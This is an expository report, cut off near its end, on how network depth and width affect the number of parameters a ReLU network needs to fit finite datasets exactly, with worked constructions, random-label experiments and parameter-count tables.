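# Depth versus width in fitting finite datasets exactly

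## What it means to fit a finite dataset exactly

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. Training changes those constants to make the function's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The network fits the dataset exactly when its output matches the label on every example. The literature also calls this memorization or interpolation.

Theorists who study exact fitting ask only whether a solution exists, not whether training would find it. Given N different inputs, each a list of d numbers, they ask how large a network must be so that, for any choice of labels, even pure noise, some setting of its parameters returns every label exactly. A designer can enlarge a network by making it wider or deeper. Since about 2020, a series of explicit constructions has shown that, under specific conditions, adding depth can require far fewer parameters than adding width.

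### The network, and how to count it

A neural network is built from units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The activation used here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The final layer has no activation, and the layers before it are called hidden layers.

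A network with one input x, one hidden layer of two units, and one output can fit the dataset that pairs the inputs 0, 1, 2 with the labels 0, 1, 0. The hidden units compute σ(x) and σ(x − 1), and the output is σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1), which equals 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 at x = 2. The graph is flat until 0, rises to a peak at 1, and then falls, so it has three straight pieces and two breakpoints, the places where the slope changes. To fit the labels 5, −1, 3 instead, only the output needs to change, to 5 − 6σ(x) + 10σ(x − 1). Any other three labels can be fitted the same way, with the output bias setting the first label, the first output weight setting the slope between 0 and 1, and the second setting the change of slope at 1.

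Width W is the largest number of units in any hidden layer, here 2. Depth L is the number of hidden layers, here 1. The parameter count P is the number of weights and biases, here 7 (two input weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and one output bias). Adding a second hidden layer of two units raises P to 13. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives every output of the layer before, each further hidden layer of width W adds W² + W parameters. P is therefore about W²L when d is small, so it grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width.

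Papers differ in how they count both layers and parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, count only hidden layers, as this report does. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, count the output layer as well, so their depths are reduced by one here. They also count only non-zero weights. In the small network above, the first hidden bias and the output bias are both zero, so leaving them out reduces the count from 7 to 5. In a narrow network, the total and non-zero counts differ by at most a constant factor. In a wide network, the gap can be much larger, since two neighbouring layers of a thousand units have a million possible connections and a construction may use only a few thousand.

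### One dataset, one set of points, every dataset

Three different claims go by the name of fitting N points.

The weakest notion of exact fitting concerns a single dataset with fixed labels. This can be trivial, since a constant function fits the data if all the labels are the same.

A stronger claim is that a class of functions can fit the same inputs with any labels. A class shatters a set of N points if, for each of the 2^N ways of splitting the points into two groups, some function in the class produces that split. For a network with real-valued output, the sign of the output determines the group. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Only one set of that size has to be shattered, so a proof of a lower bound can use conveniently chosen inputs. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds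 for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves its lower bound with inputs built from vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Exact fitting in the full sense lets the inputs vary as well as the labels. For every dataset in a stated class, some setting of the weights must reproduce every label. The architecture is fixed before the dataset is chosen, but the weights can depend on the dataset in any way.

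Straight lines in the plane illustrate the difference between the last two claims. A line puts every point on one side in group A and every point on the other side in group B. Lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, so they shatter that set. They shatter no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. But if three points lie in a row, no line can label them A, B, A in order. A VC dimension of 3 therefore guarantees that lines shatter at least one set of three points, but not every such set.

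A network that can fit every N-point dataset in a class shatters every N-point set in it, so its VC dimension is at least N. An upper bound on VC dimension therefore gives a lower bound on the size of any network that can fit all these datasets. But a large VC dimension does not guarantee that a network can fit a given dataset, because it only requires shattering one set of points. Vardi and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, fitting all sets is no harder than shattering one, provided the points are some minimum distance apart.

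### Distance, labels and order notation

The standard condition on the inputs is that they all lie in a ball of radius 1 and any two are at least a distance δ apart, where δ is called the separation. Without such a condition, an adversary who picks the data can put pairs of inputs with opposite labels arbitrarily close together throughout the dataset.

How small δ has to be depends on the dimension. A million points on the interval from −1 to 1 leave a smallest gap of at most about two millionths, but points in higher dimensions can be farther apart. Yang and Yang bound the separation in d dimensions by comparing volumes. Balls of radius δ/2 around the points do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/2, so N is at most (1 + 2/δ)^d. For a million points in ten dimensions, this limits the separation to about two thirds. Depth can save parameters when δ shrinks like a power of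 N, such as 1/N², but Siegel (2023) proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that it saves at most a constant factor when δ shrinks exponentially with N.

It also matters whether the labels come from a finite set of C possibilities, such as ten image categories, or can be arbitrary real numbers. A million yes-or-no labels take a million binary digits, or 125 kilobytes, and N labels with C possibilities each take N·log₂C binary digits. A single real number can have infinitely many digits, so there is no limit to how much information the network may have to store for real-valued labels. The savings from depth apply to finite label sets, and to real-valued labels only when an approximate fit is enough.

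Most results use order notation. O(N) means at most some constant times N, Ω(N) means at least some constant times N, and Θ(N) means both. A tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out too, so √(N log N) counts as Õ(√N). The notation describes growth as N increases, so it does not give the number of parameters for any particular N.

### Fitting random labels

Exact fitting used to look like a sign of a bad model. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees good predictions on new data when the class of functions has small capacity, measured for example by VC dimension, but it gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit any labelling. Practitioners nevertheless trained large networks to zero training error and got good predictions on new data.

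In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks could still reach a perfect training score when the labels were random. They took the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR10, which fall into ten categories such as dogs and ships, and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. They then trained the networks with the settings they had used for the real data. Nothing in the random labels carries over to new images, so test accuracy has to be near 10 percent, the rate of guessing.

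It did, or nearly did. The percentages below are from runs that used neither weight decay (a penalty on large weights) nor random cropping of the training images. Inception and AlexNet are image-recognition networks, used here in smaller versions, and the other two are plain fully connected networks.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
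|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| 3 hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| 1 hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The last row can be used to check the counting rules. Each cropped image has 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. The 512 hidden units have 2,353 parameters each and the ten outputs have 513 each, for a total of 1,209,866.

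Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, with no retuning and the explicit regularizers switched off. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted them. Training started making progress sooner than with real images and random labels. They suggest that random images are easier to tell apart because they lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. This explanation is a guess, but it would be a practical example of the separation condition.

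With weight decay as a regularizer, the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them.

The experiment bears on what Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call effective capacity, which is informally the size of the set of functions that the training procedure can reach. Since the labels were random and nobody tuned the training to suit them, the experiment is good evidence that training could fit nearly any labelling of that one set of images, which comes close to shattering it. It is not evidence that training could do the same for every set of 50,000 points. Nor does it show how small a network could have been, because even the smallest one had 24 parameters per image. The same paper contains a proof that a network with one hidden layer and 2N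 + d parameters can fit any N points, which for these images and a single output comes to 102,352 parameters.

The puzzle about prediction remains a decade after the experiment. In current explanations, training tends to find simple functions among all those that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that these explanations still lack a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good predictions.

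### A million points

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. Test error often peaks near that size and then falls again as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

Belkin and colleagues expected the threshold for fitting a dataset exactly to be at least one parameter per data point, multiplied by the number of outputs. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, as expected. By the same rule, ImageNet might require a billion. The rule matches the intuition that fitting N arbitrary labels requires N adjustable parameters.

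The rule is wrong as a statement about which networks exist when there are finitely many labels and the points are separated. For a million points with two possible labels and a small d, the one-hidden-layer recipe uses a million hidden units and just over two million parameters. Vardi and colleagues proved that a very deep network only 12 units wide can fit such a dataset with Õ(√N) parameters, where √N is 1,000 in this example.

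The depth bound begins with a term of order √(N log N), which for a million points is about 4,500, taking logarithms to base 2 and a constant of one. A fully connected layer of width 12 has 156 parameters, so this term alone gives about 700,000 parameters rather than one thousand. The remaining terms and the true constants could remove the rest of the advantage over two million. For a trillion points, the same estimate gives about one billion parameters against two trillion. The questions are whether a deeper network can fit a million points with far fewer than two million parameters, and why depth makes the requirement grow like √N when the obvious count grows like N.

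## One breakpoint per data point, in a wide layer or a narrow stack

The simplest network that fits N arbitrary real labels maps each input to a single number, then draws a jagged line through the N resulting points, with one hidden unit per point. The 2N + d count comes from this network. The inputs must be distinct but need no minimum separation δ.

### Projecting the inputs onto a line

The dot product v·x turns an input x with d coordinates into a single number. Here v is a direction, also written as a list of d numbers, and v·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This projects each input perpendicularly onto a line along v. The direction must be chosen so that no two inputs in the dataset land on the same point, because the rest of the network would give them the same output and they may have different labels.

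Projecting onto a direction v merges two inputs only if v is perpendicular to the segment between them. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (1, 0) merges (0, 0) with (0, 1), but (1, 2) sends the three inputs to 0, 1 and 2. In the plane, each pair of inputs rules out one line of directions, and in three dimensions each pair rules out a plane. Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that some direction always remains, since N inputs have N(N − 1)/2 pairs and finitely many planes cannot fill the space. Nearly every direction works, and the lecture notes *Memorization* suggest picking v at random.

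Projecting onto a random direction can still put two inputs extremely close together. In these constructions that only makes some weights large, but the networks with about √N parameters need a projection with a guaranteed minimum gap between inputs.

### Solving for the weights one at a time

Let z₁ < z₂ < … < z_N be the projected inputs and y₁, …, y_N their labels. Hidden unit j computes σ(z − b_j), which is zero up to the breakpoint b_j and then rises with slope 1. If b₁ < z₁ and z_{j−1} ≤ b_j < z_j for every j ≥ 2, then unit j outputs zero at every data point before z_j and a positive number at z_j and every later data point.

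The network's output is f(z) = w₁σ(z − b₁) + … + w_Nσ(z − b_N). At z₁ only the first unit is active, so the equation f(z₁) = y₁ contains a single unknown, w₁. At z₂ two units are active, but w₁ already has its value, so the equation gives w₂. In general,

w_i = [y_i − w₁(z_i − b₁) − … − w_{i−1}(z_i − b_{i−1})] / (z_i − b_i).

The denominator is always positive, so no step can fail.

Take the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, and put the breakpoints at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The four units have these outputs:

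| Point | σ(x) | σ(x − 1) | σ(x − 2) | σ(x − 3) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit outputs form a triangular matrix, with zeros everywhere above the diagonal. The row for point 1 gives w₁ = 1. The row for point 2 gives 2 + w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −2. The row for point 3 gives 3 − 4 + w₃ = 0, so w₃ = 1, and the row for point 4 gives 4 − 6 + 2 + w₄ = 1, so w₄ = 1. The network is

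f(x) = σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2) + σ(x − 3).

Its values are f(1) = 1, f(2) = 2 − 2 = 0, f(3) = 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and f(4) = 4 − 6 + 2 + 1 = 1, as required.

As in the three-point example, each weight is a change in slope. The graph of f has slope 1 between 0 and 1, then −1, then 0, then 1, so the weights are +1, −2, +1 and +1. Peyré (2026) writes a piecewise linear approximation of the exponential function in the same way in *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*.

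The proof works for any breakpoints in the allowed ranges, but some choices are much better than others. Suppose the breakpoints sit only 0.1 before each point, at 0.9, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9. The procedure then gives the weights 10, −110, 1,000 and −8,990. Each new unit has to correct the combined output of the earlier units within a distance of 0.1, so its slope has to be steep. The network still fits all four points, but between 3 and 4 its output climbs to 810. If each breakpoint instead sits on the previous data point, f joins neighbouring points with straight segments.

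### What the count of 2N + d leaves out

The construction has N hidden units. Its free parameters are the d coordinates of v, the N breakpoints and the N output weights, 2N + d in total.

This total counts v once, although all N units use it. A standard fully connected layer stores a separate copy of the d input weights for every unit, which brings the total to N(d + 2) + 1, including an output bias. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, the standard layer has about 118 million parameters, compared with 102,352 for 2N + d.

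A second hidden layer removes most of this difference. The first layer has a single unit that computes the projection, with a bias large enough to keep the result positive so that the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Each of the N units in the next layer then needs one input weight, one bias and one output weight. The total is 3N + d + 2 parameters, or 152,354 for the same images.

The unit count does not depend on the ReLU. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) proves that N units in one hidden layer suffice for any activation that is not a polynomial. Each possible unit produces a list of N outputs, one for each data point. If the activation is not a polynomial, these lists span the whole space of N-number lists, so some N of them form a basis, and every list of labels is a weighted sum of the lists in that basis.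 A polynomial activation of degree k fails because a weighted sum of its units still has degree at most k, however many units the layer has. With one input, such a sum has only k + 1 coefficients, too few to fit k + 2 arbitrary labels.

### More input dimensions, fewer units

Projecting inputs onto a line discards almost all information about their positions. A unit with d input weights can use that information, so one group of units can fit d data points together.

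Eric Baum showed this in 1988 for yes-or-no labels and threshold units, which output 1 when their input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Baum assumed the points are in general position, meaning no hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on) contains more than d of them.

By assumption, the hyperplane through any d points with label 1 contains no other data point, so a thin enough slab around it doesn't either. Subtracting one threshold unit from another with the same weights and a slightly different bias gives 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. Repeating this for further groups of d points covers every point with label 1. If label 1 is more common, the network covers the points with label 0 instead and flips the answer, which takes one more unit. There are at most N/2 points to cover, in groups of d, with two units per group, so about N/d units are enough. For 100 points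 in the plane, 25 thin strips and about 50 units fit any yes-or-no labelling.

Bubeck and colleagues extended the construction to ReLU units and arbitrary real labels. Their building block is a pair of ReLU units with input weights u and u + δv, where δ is a tiny step, not the separation. The block subtracts the first unit's output from the second's and divides by δ. The result is 0 on the side of the hyperplane u·x = b where both units are off, and v·x on the side where both are on, because everything but the difference in weights cancels. δ has to be small enough that no data point falls where only one unit is on.

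The pair therefore acts as the linear function v·x on one side of a hyperplane and as 0 on the other. Subtracting a second such pair with a slightly shifted bias leaves v·x inside a thin slab and 0 outside it. The slab contains d data points, and we find a v that fits their labels by solving d linear equations in d unknowns. (If the slab's hyperplane passes through the origin, the equations may have no solution, and the data must first be shifted.) Four units thus fit d points, and 4⌈N/d⌉ units fit all N, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

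The number of parameters hardly changes. A unit with d inputs has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, so N/d units have about N parameters. For a million points in general position in 1,000 dimensions, the counts are:

| Construction | Labels | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, one ReLU unit per point | any real numbers | 1,000,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Thin slabs, threshold units | two classes | at most 1,003 | about 1.0 million |
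| Thin slabs, ReLU units | any real numbers | 4,000 | about 4.0 million |

The ReLU slabs use 250 times fewer units than the projection but twice as many parameters. They also need very large weights, because the step δ appears in a denominator. Bubeck and colleagues measure a network's total weight by multiplying each unit's output weight by the length of its input weight vector (bias included) and summing the absolute values. On random points with random labels, the slab network has a total weight of at least order N²/√d, while any network that fits such data even roughly needs at least order √N. They also found a network with a total weight close to √N, but it fits the labels only approximately, and only when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

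General position matters as well. If all the inputs lie on one line in 1,000-dimensional space, the extra dimensions don't help. Along that line, a layer of W units has at most W breakpoints. If the labels alternate between 0 and 1 at evenly spaced points, each straight piece can fit at most two of the N points, so the layer needs at least N/2 − 1 units.

### Turning the layer on its side

Depth is another way to avoid a wide layer, including for inputs on a line. The wide layer computes N terms of the form w_jσ(z − b_j) in parallel, and the output adds them up. A narrow network can compute the same terms one after another with three units per hidden layer: one copies the input z, one computes σ(z − b_j) for the current breakpoint, and one holds the total of the terms so far.

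Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, call the chain of copying units the source channel and the chain of totals the collation channel. Both channels pass through ReLUs, so their values must never be negative. Shifting the inputs so that none is negative is enough for the source channel. For the collation channel, the network adds a constant large enough to keep the total nonnegative and subtracts it at the end.

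For the four-point example, a constant of 2 is enough. The input x = 4 passes through the network as follows:

| Hidden layer | Copy of input | New unit | Total so far | Stored value (total + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | σ(4) = 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | σ(4 − 1) = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | σ(4 − 2) = 2 | 4 − 2·3 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | σ(4 − 3) = 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 2 |

The output layer adds the last term, 1, to the stored 2 and subtracts the constant 2, giving the correct label, 1. Without the constant, the ReLU in layer 3 would have replaced −2 with 0, and the output would have been 3.

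This network computes exactly the same function as the wide layer on the interval from 0 to 4, but it uses more parameters. The wide layer with four units has 13, and the stack of four layers with three units each has 46. Many of the 46 are zero, but the stack still has about five non-zero parameters per breakpoint, compared with three in the wide layer, because it has to pass the input and the total along at every step.

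### The same price for every shape

Adding several breakpoints per layer produces networks with shapes between a single wide layer and a very narrow stack, but it wastes parameters if the layers are fully connected. A layer of width 100 would add 98 breakpoints, since two units are used for copying, and it would have 10,100 parameters, most of them zero.

Daubechies and colleagues use the connections more efficiently, with a construction in which each pair of layers of width W adds about W²/6 breakpoints. It can add this many because each unit in the second layer receives a jagged combination of the first layer's outputs, and its ReLU creates a new breakpoint wherever that combination crosses zero. A pair of layers of width 100 adds 1,568 breakpoints and uses about 20,000 parameters. For any fixed width of at least 4, the full network can produce any piecewise linear function with n breakpoints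 using at most a constant times n parameters.

Yang and Yang use a similar result with explicit constants. For any whole numbers a and b, a network of width 6a + 2 and depth 2b can produce any piecewise linear function with up to 6a²b breakpoints on a bounded interval. Here is what a million freely placed breakpoints cost when the input is a single number:

| Width | Hidden layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
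| 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.0 million |
| 602 | 34 | 12.0 million |
| 62 | 3,334 | 13.0 million |
| 8 | 333,334 | 24.0 million |

The first row is the plain wide layer, and the others follow from the lemma. The exact figures depend on how efficient each construction is, but in every deep network W²L is a fixed multiple of N. Doubling the width therefore cuts the required depth to about a quarter and leaves the number of parameters roughly the same. No network can fit arbitrary real labels with fewer than order N parameters, and the same is true for labels that take only two values if the points may be extremely close together.

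### Merging points instead of adding breakpoints

Hernández and Zuazua fit the data with two units per layer and no running total. Their network moves the data points layer by layer until all points with the same label are in the same place. A ReLU layer can merge points because it sends every input on the inactive side of all its units to zero. Later layers cannot separate merged points, so the network must never merge points with different labels.

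Four points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels A, B, A and B show how the merging works. The first hidden layer computes p = σ(x − 2.5) and q = σ(1.5 − x), which folds the line around the point 2. It maps the four points, in order, to (p, q) = (0, 0.5), (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The sum p + q is 0.5 for both A points, 0 for the point 2 and 1.5 for the point 4.

The second layer computes r = σ(p + q − 0.75) and s = σ(0.25 − p − q). Both are zero when p + q is between 0.25 and 0.75, so both A points land on (r, s) = (0, 0). The B points go to (0, 0.25) and (0.75, 0). A third layer with one unit, σ(0.5 − r − 3s), then gives 0.5 for the A points and 0 for the B points. The output layer doubles this to give the labels, 1 for A and 0 for B.

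For N points with C classes, the construction has four stages:

1. One layer projects the inputs onto a line so that they stay distinct.
2. A further 2N layers merge each class into a single point. In the worst case, every point has neighbours from other classes, and bringing it into its class takes two layers, one to fold the line and one to merge. The folds often need a tilt so that points from different classes don't collide.
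3. The C merged points may now be in any order, and 2C + 1 layers sort them along a line by label.
4. The last 2C − 3 layers stretch or shrink the gaps until each merged point sits exactly on the number of its class, 0, 1, 2 and so on.

In the worst case, the network has 2N + 4C − 1 layers: 2N + 4C − 2 hidden layers and a single output unit. For the four-point example, that gives 14 hidden layers, though three were enough. The input dimension d affects only the size of the first layer. Hernández and Zuazua have also published code that builds the network for two classes directly from the data, with no training.

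A network of width 1 cannot fit every dataset. It computes one projection v·x and then applies a chain of monotone functions, so its output is a monotone function of v·x. This rules out fitting three inputs on a line with the labels 0, 1, 0 in order. Any projection either keeps the middle input between the other two, in which case the output would have to rise and then fall, or maps all three to the same point, in which case their outputs are equal.

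Hernández and Zuazua count 8N + 12C + 2d − 4 parameters, or two for each unit. A fully connected layer with two units has six weights and biases, so counting all of them gives about 12N. For a million points in two classes, the narrow network has 2,000,006 hidden layers and about 12 million parameters, compared with two or three million for the wide layer.

### Why a longer assembly line saves nothing

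All these networks use a few parameters for each data point. In the wide layer, each point has its own breakpoint and change of slope. In the narrow stack, those two numbers have their own layer, and in the merging network each point has its own pair of folds. Adding depth allows the layers to be narrower, but it doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed to fit the same data.

Using fewer weights would require some of them to serve many data points at once. Depth makes this possible in principle, because a layer can apply the same operation to every piece that the earlier layers have produced. Daubechies and colleagues note that L layers of width W can create roughly W^L breakpoints, far more than the number of parameters. But the network has little freedom over where these breakpoints fall and how the slope changes at each. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that the pieces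 of such a function depend on one another, and that the network cannot represent most functions with that many breakpoints. Fitting arbitrary labels requires an independent choice at every data point, so a network with fewer than N parameters has to get those choices from something other than a separate weight for each breakpoint.

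## Two hidden layers with about √N units each

Two layers of about √N units each have about N weights between them, so a network can have one adjustable number per data point without having one unit per data point. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) gives an explicit construction with two hidden layers of about 2√N ReLU units each. The network fits any N distinct inputs, however close together, with any real labels between −1 and 1. Labels outside that range can be rescaled.

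### Ramps in the first layer

The construction is simplest with the hard-tanh activation instead of ReLU. Hard-tanh leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged, and turns lower inputs into −1 and higher inputs into 1. Two ReLU units and a constant reproduce it, since hard-tanh(z) = σ(z + 1) − σ(z − 1) − 1.

As in the wide layer, the construction first projects the inputs onto a line along a random direction. It then divides the projected points, in order, into p groups of q neighbours, where p and q are even and pq = N. The first hidden layer has one hard-tanh unit for each group. Across its group, the unit's output rises steadily from −1 to 1 if the unit is odd-numbered and falls steadily from 1 to −1 if it is even-numbered, so it has a different value at each of the q points. Before and after the group, the output is constant.

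For 16 points at 1, 2, …, 16, with four groups of four, the first-layer units have these outputs:

| Unit | Input to the unit | Points 1–4 | Points 5–8 | Points 9–12 | Points 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x − 2.5)/2 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (6.5 − x)/2 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (x − 10.5)/2 | −1 | −1 | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | (14.5 − x)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 |

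### Zigzags in the second layer

Each second-layer unit computes its own weighted sum of the four ramps, plus a bias. If the weights are positive, the sum rises across groups 1 and 3 and falls across groups 2 and 4. The slope in each group depends only on the weight of that group's ramp. When the slopes are steep, only one point per group has a sum between −1 and 1, and the hard-tanh outputs −1 or 1 at all the others. The unit can therefore return the correct label at one point in each group, four points in all.

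Second-layer unit 1 serves points 1, 8, 9 and 16. Suppose their labels are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The weights 8, 8, 4 and 4 with the bias −1.5 then give:

| Points | Weighted sum | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 4.5, 8.5, 12.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 12.5, 8.5, 4.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | −0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | −0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16 | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, 1, −0.5 |

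These four weights and the bias must satisfy four linear equations, one per label. Since there are five unknowns and only four equations, the zigzag can be made as steep as necessary. For example, adding 4 to every weight and subtracting 1 from the bias leaves the sum unchanged at points 1, 8, 9 and 16 and pushes it further from zero at the other points. Yun and colleagues prove that the equations always have a solution and that the zigzag can always be made steep enough in this way.

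The other three units work in the same way. Unit k serves the k-th point from the left in odd-numbered groups and the k-th from the right in even-numbered groups. Unit 2 therefore serves points 2, 7, 10 and 15, unit 3 serves 3, 6, 11 and 14, and unit 4 serves 4, 5, 12 and 13. Units 2 and 4 use negative weights, so their zigzags start by falling.

### Adding the outputs

The output layer adds the four second-layer units together. At any point, one unit returns the label y and the other three return −1 or 1:

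| Point | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 1 | −1 | 1 | y + 1 |
| 2 | 1 | y | −1 | 1 | y + 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | y | 1 | y + 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | y | y + 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | y | y + 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | y | 1 | y + 1 |
| 7 | 1 | y | −1 | 1 | y + 1 |
| 8 | y | 1 | −1 | 1 | y + 1 |

Points 9 to 16 repeat the same pattern. The sum is always the label plus 1, so an output bias of −1 makes the fit exact.

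This is why half the units use negative weights. If all four zigzags started by rising, the three unwanted outputs would add up to −3 at the points of unit 1, −1 at those of unit 2, 1 at those of unit 3 and 3 at those of unit 4. No single output bias could cancel all four sums.

### Why the widths must multiply to 4N

Each data point corresponds to one connection between the hidden layers. Point 7 is in group 2 and belongs to second-layer unit 2, so its connection runs from first-layer unit 2 to second-layer unit 2. With p units in the first layer and q in the second, there are pq = N such connections.

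A ReLU network needs two units for each hard-tanh unit in both layers, so the widths become 2p and 2q, and their product is 4N. Since p and q must be even, the exact condition for widths W₁ and W₂ is 4⌊W₁/4⌋⌊W₂/4⌋ ≥ N, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

For the 16 points, this takes 8 + 8 = 16 ReLU units, the same number as a single wide layer with one unit per point. The advantage grows with N. A million points with scalar labels need 2,000 + 2,000 units, 250 times fewer than the wide layer. Widths of 400 and 10,000 would also work, but equal widths give the smallest total.

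The lemma that Yang and Yang use for piecewise linear functions leads to the same scaling. By this lemma, a network with two hidden layers of 2,456 units each can have a million freely placed breakpoints.

### A million images in 1,000 classes

A classifier usually has one output per class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The construction can share its first layer among all C outputs, but each output needs its own second-layer units, so the condition becomes W₁W₂ ≥ 4NC. For a million images in 1,000 classes, two equally wide layers would need about 63,000 units each.

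Yun and colleagues avoid this with a third hidden layer. They assign each class a different number between −1 and 1, and the first two layers fit that number as a scalar label. The third layer has four ReLU units per class, which together form a narrow tent that equals 1 at the class's number and 0 at the numbers of all other classes. With widths of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000, the network fits a dataset the size of ImageNet using 8,000 hidden units. The only condition is that no image appears twice with different labels.

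Consider a network with 1,000 outputs and three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units. It has only 8,000 hidden units, but it has 4 million connections between the first two hidden layers, 8 million between the second and third, and 4 million to the outputs. Each input coordinate adds another 2,000.

Assuming that the inputs are in general position can also reduce the number of units needed. Yun and colleagues show that, under this assumption, one hidden layer of 106 ReLU units can fit the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates each, with any labels. Their construction with three hidden layers needs 936 units for the same data, but it works for any distinct images.

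### Fewer units, the same order of parameters

The two-layer network has 4N + (2d + 6)√N + 1 parameters. For a million points in 1,000 dimensions with scalar labels, it compares with the earlier networks as follows:

| Network | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One wide layer, every unit with its own copy of the projection | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000,001 |
| One projection unit, then one unit per point | 1,000,001 | 3,001,002 |
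| Two layers of 2,000 units | 4,000 | 6,006,001 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that their network has far fewer parameters than the one in the first row. But most of that difference comes from the first network's copies of the projection, which the network in the second row avoids. Compared with that second network, two layers of 2,000 units each have 1/250 as many units but twice as many parameters.

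Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, gives a short proof that networks with smooth activations need at least order N parameters to fit arbitrary real labels. For fixed inputs, the network maps its P parameters to a list of N outputs. If P is smaller than N, the possible outputs have zero volume in N-dimensional space, just as a smooth curve has zero area in a plane, so the network cannot produce almost any given list of labels. A ReLU network is not smooth, but for fixed inputs its parameter space splits into finitely many regions in which the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, and the argument applies to each region.

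A minimum number of parameters implies a minimum number of units, because U hidden units can have at most about U²/2 connections among them when d is small. Madden concludes that fitting N generic points (all datasets except a set of measure zero) takes about √(2N) units at any depth, and proves that 2√(2N) are enough. For a million points, about 1,414 units are needed and about 2,828 are enough. The result covers tanh, GELU and other activations that are smooth and non-polynomial around some point, but not ReLU.

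Guang-Bin Huang had already built a network of this kind in 2003, with order √N sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. His network splits the data into K groups and has N/K + 2K units in the first hidden layer and K in the second. The best choice of K gives about 3,500 units for a million points. The weights into the first layer are random, and 2K of its units act as filters that let only one group through at a time. Yun and colleagues explain that random weights do not work for the ReLU or the hard-tanh, because a unit that is flat over a whole group gives all its points the same output. They choose the weights deliberately and need no filters. Their network fits the labels exactly, while Huang's approximates them.

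### How narrow two layers can be

Yun and colleagues also prove that two ReLU layers cannot be much narrower. The proof uses the same evenly spaced points with alternating labels that a narrow single layer cannot fit. The output must alternately fall and rise along the line, so it needs at least N − 1 straight pieces.

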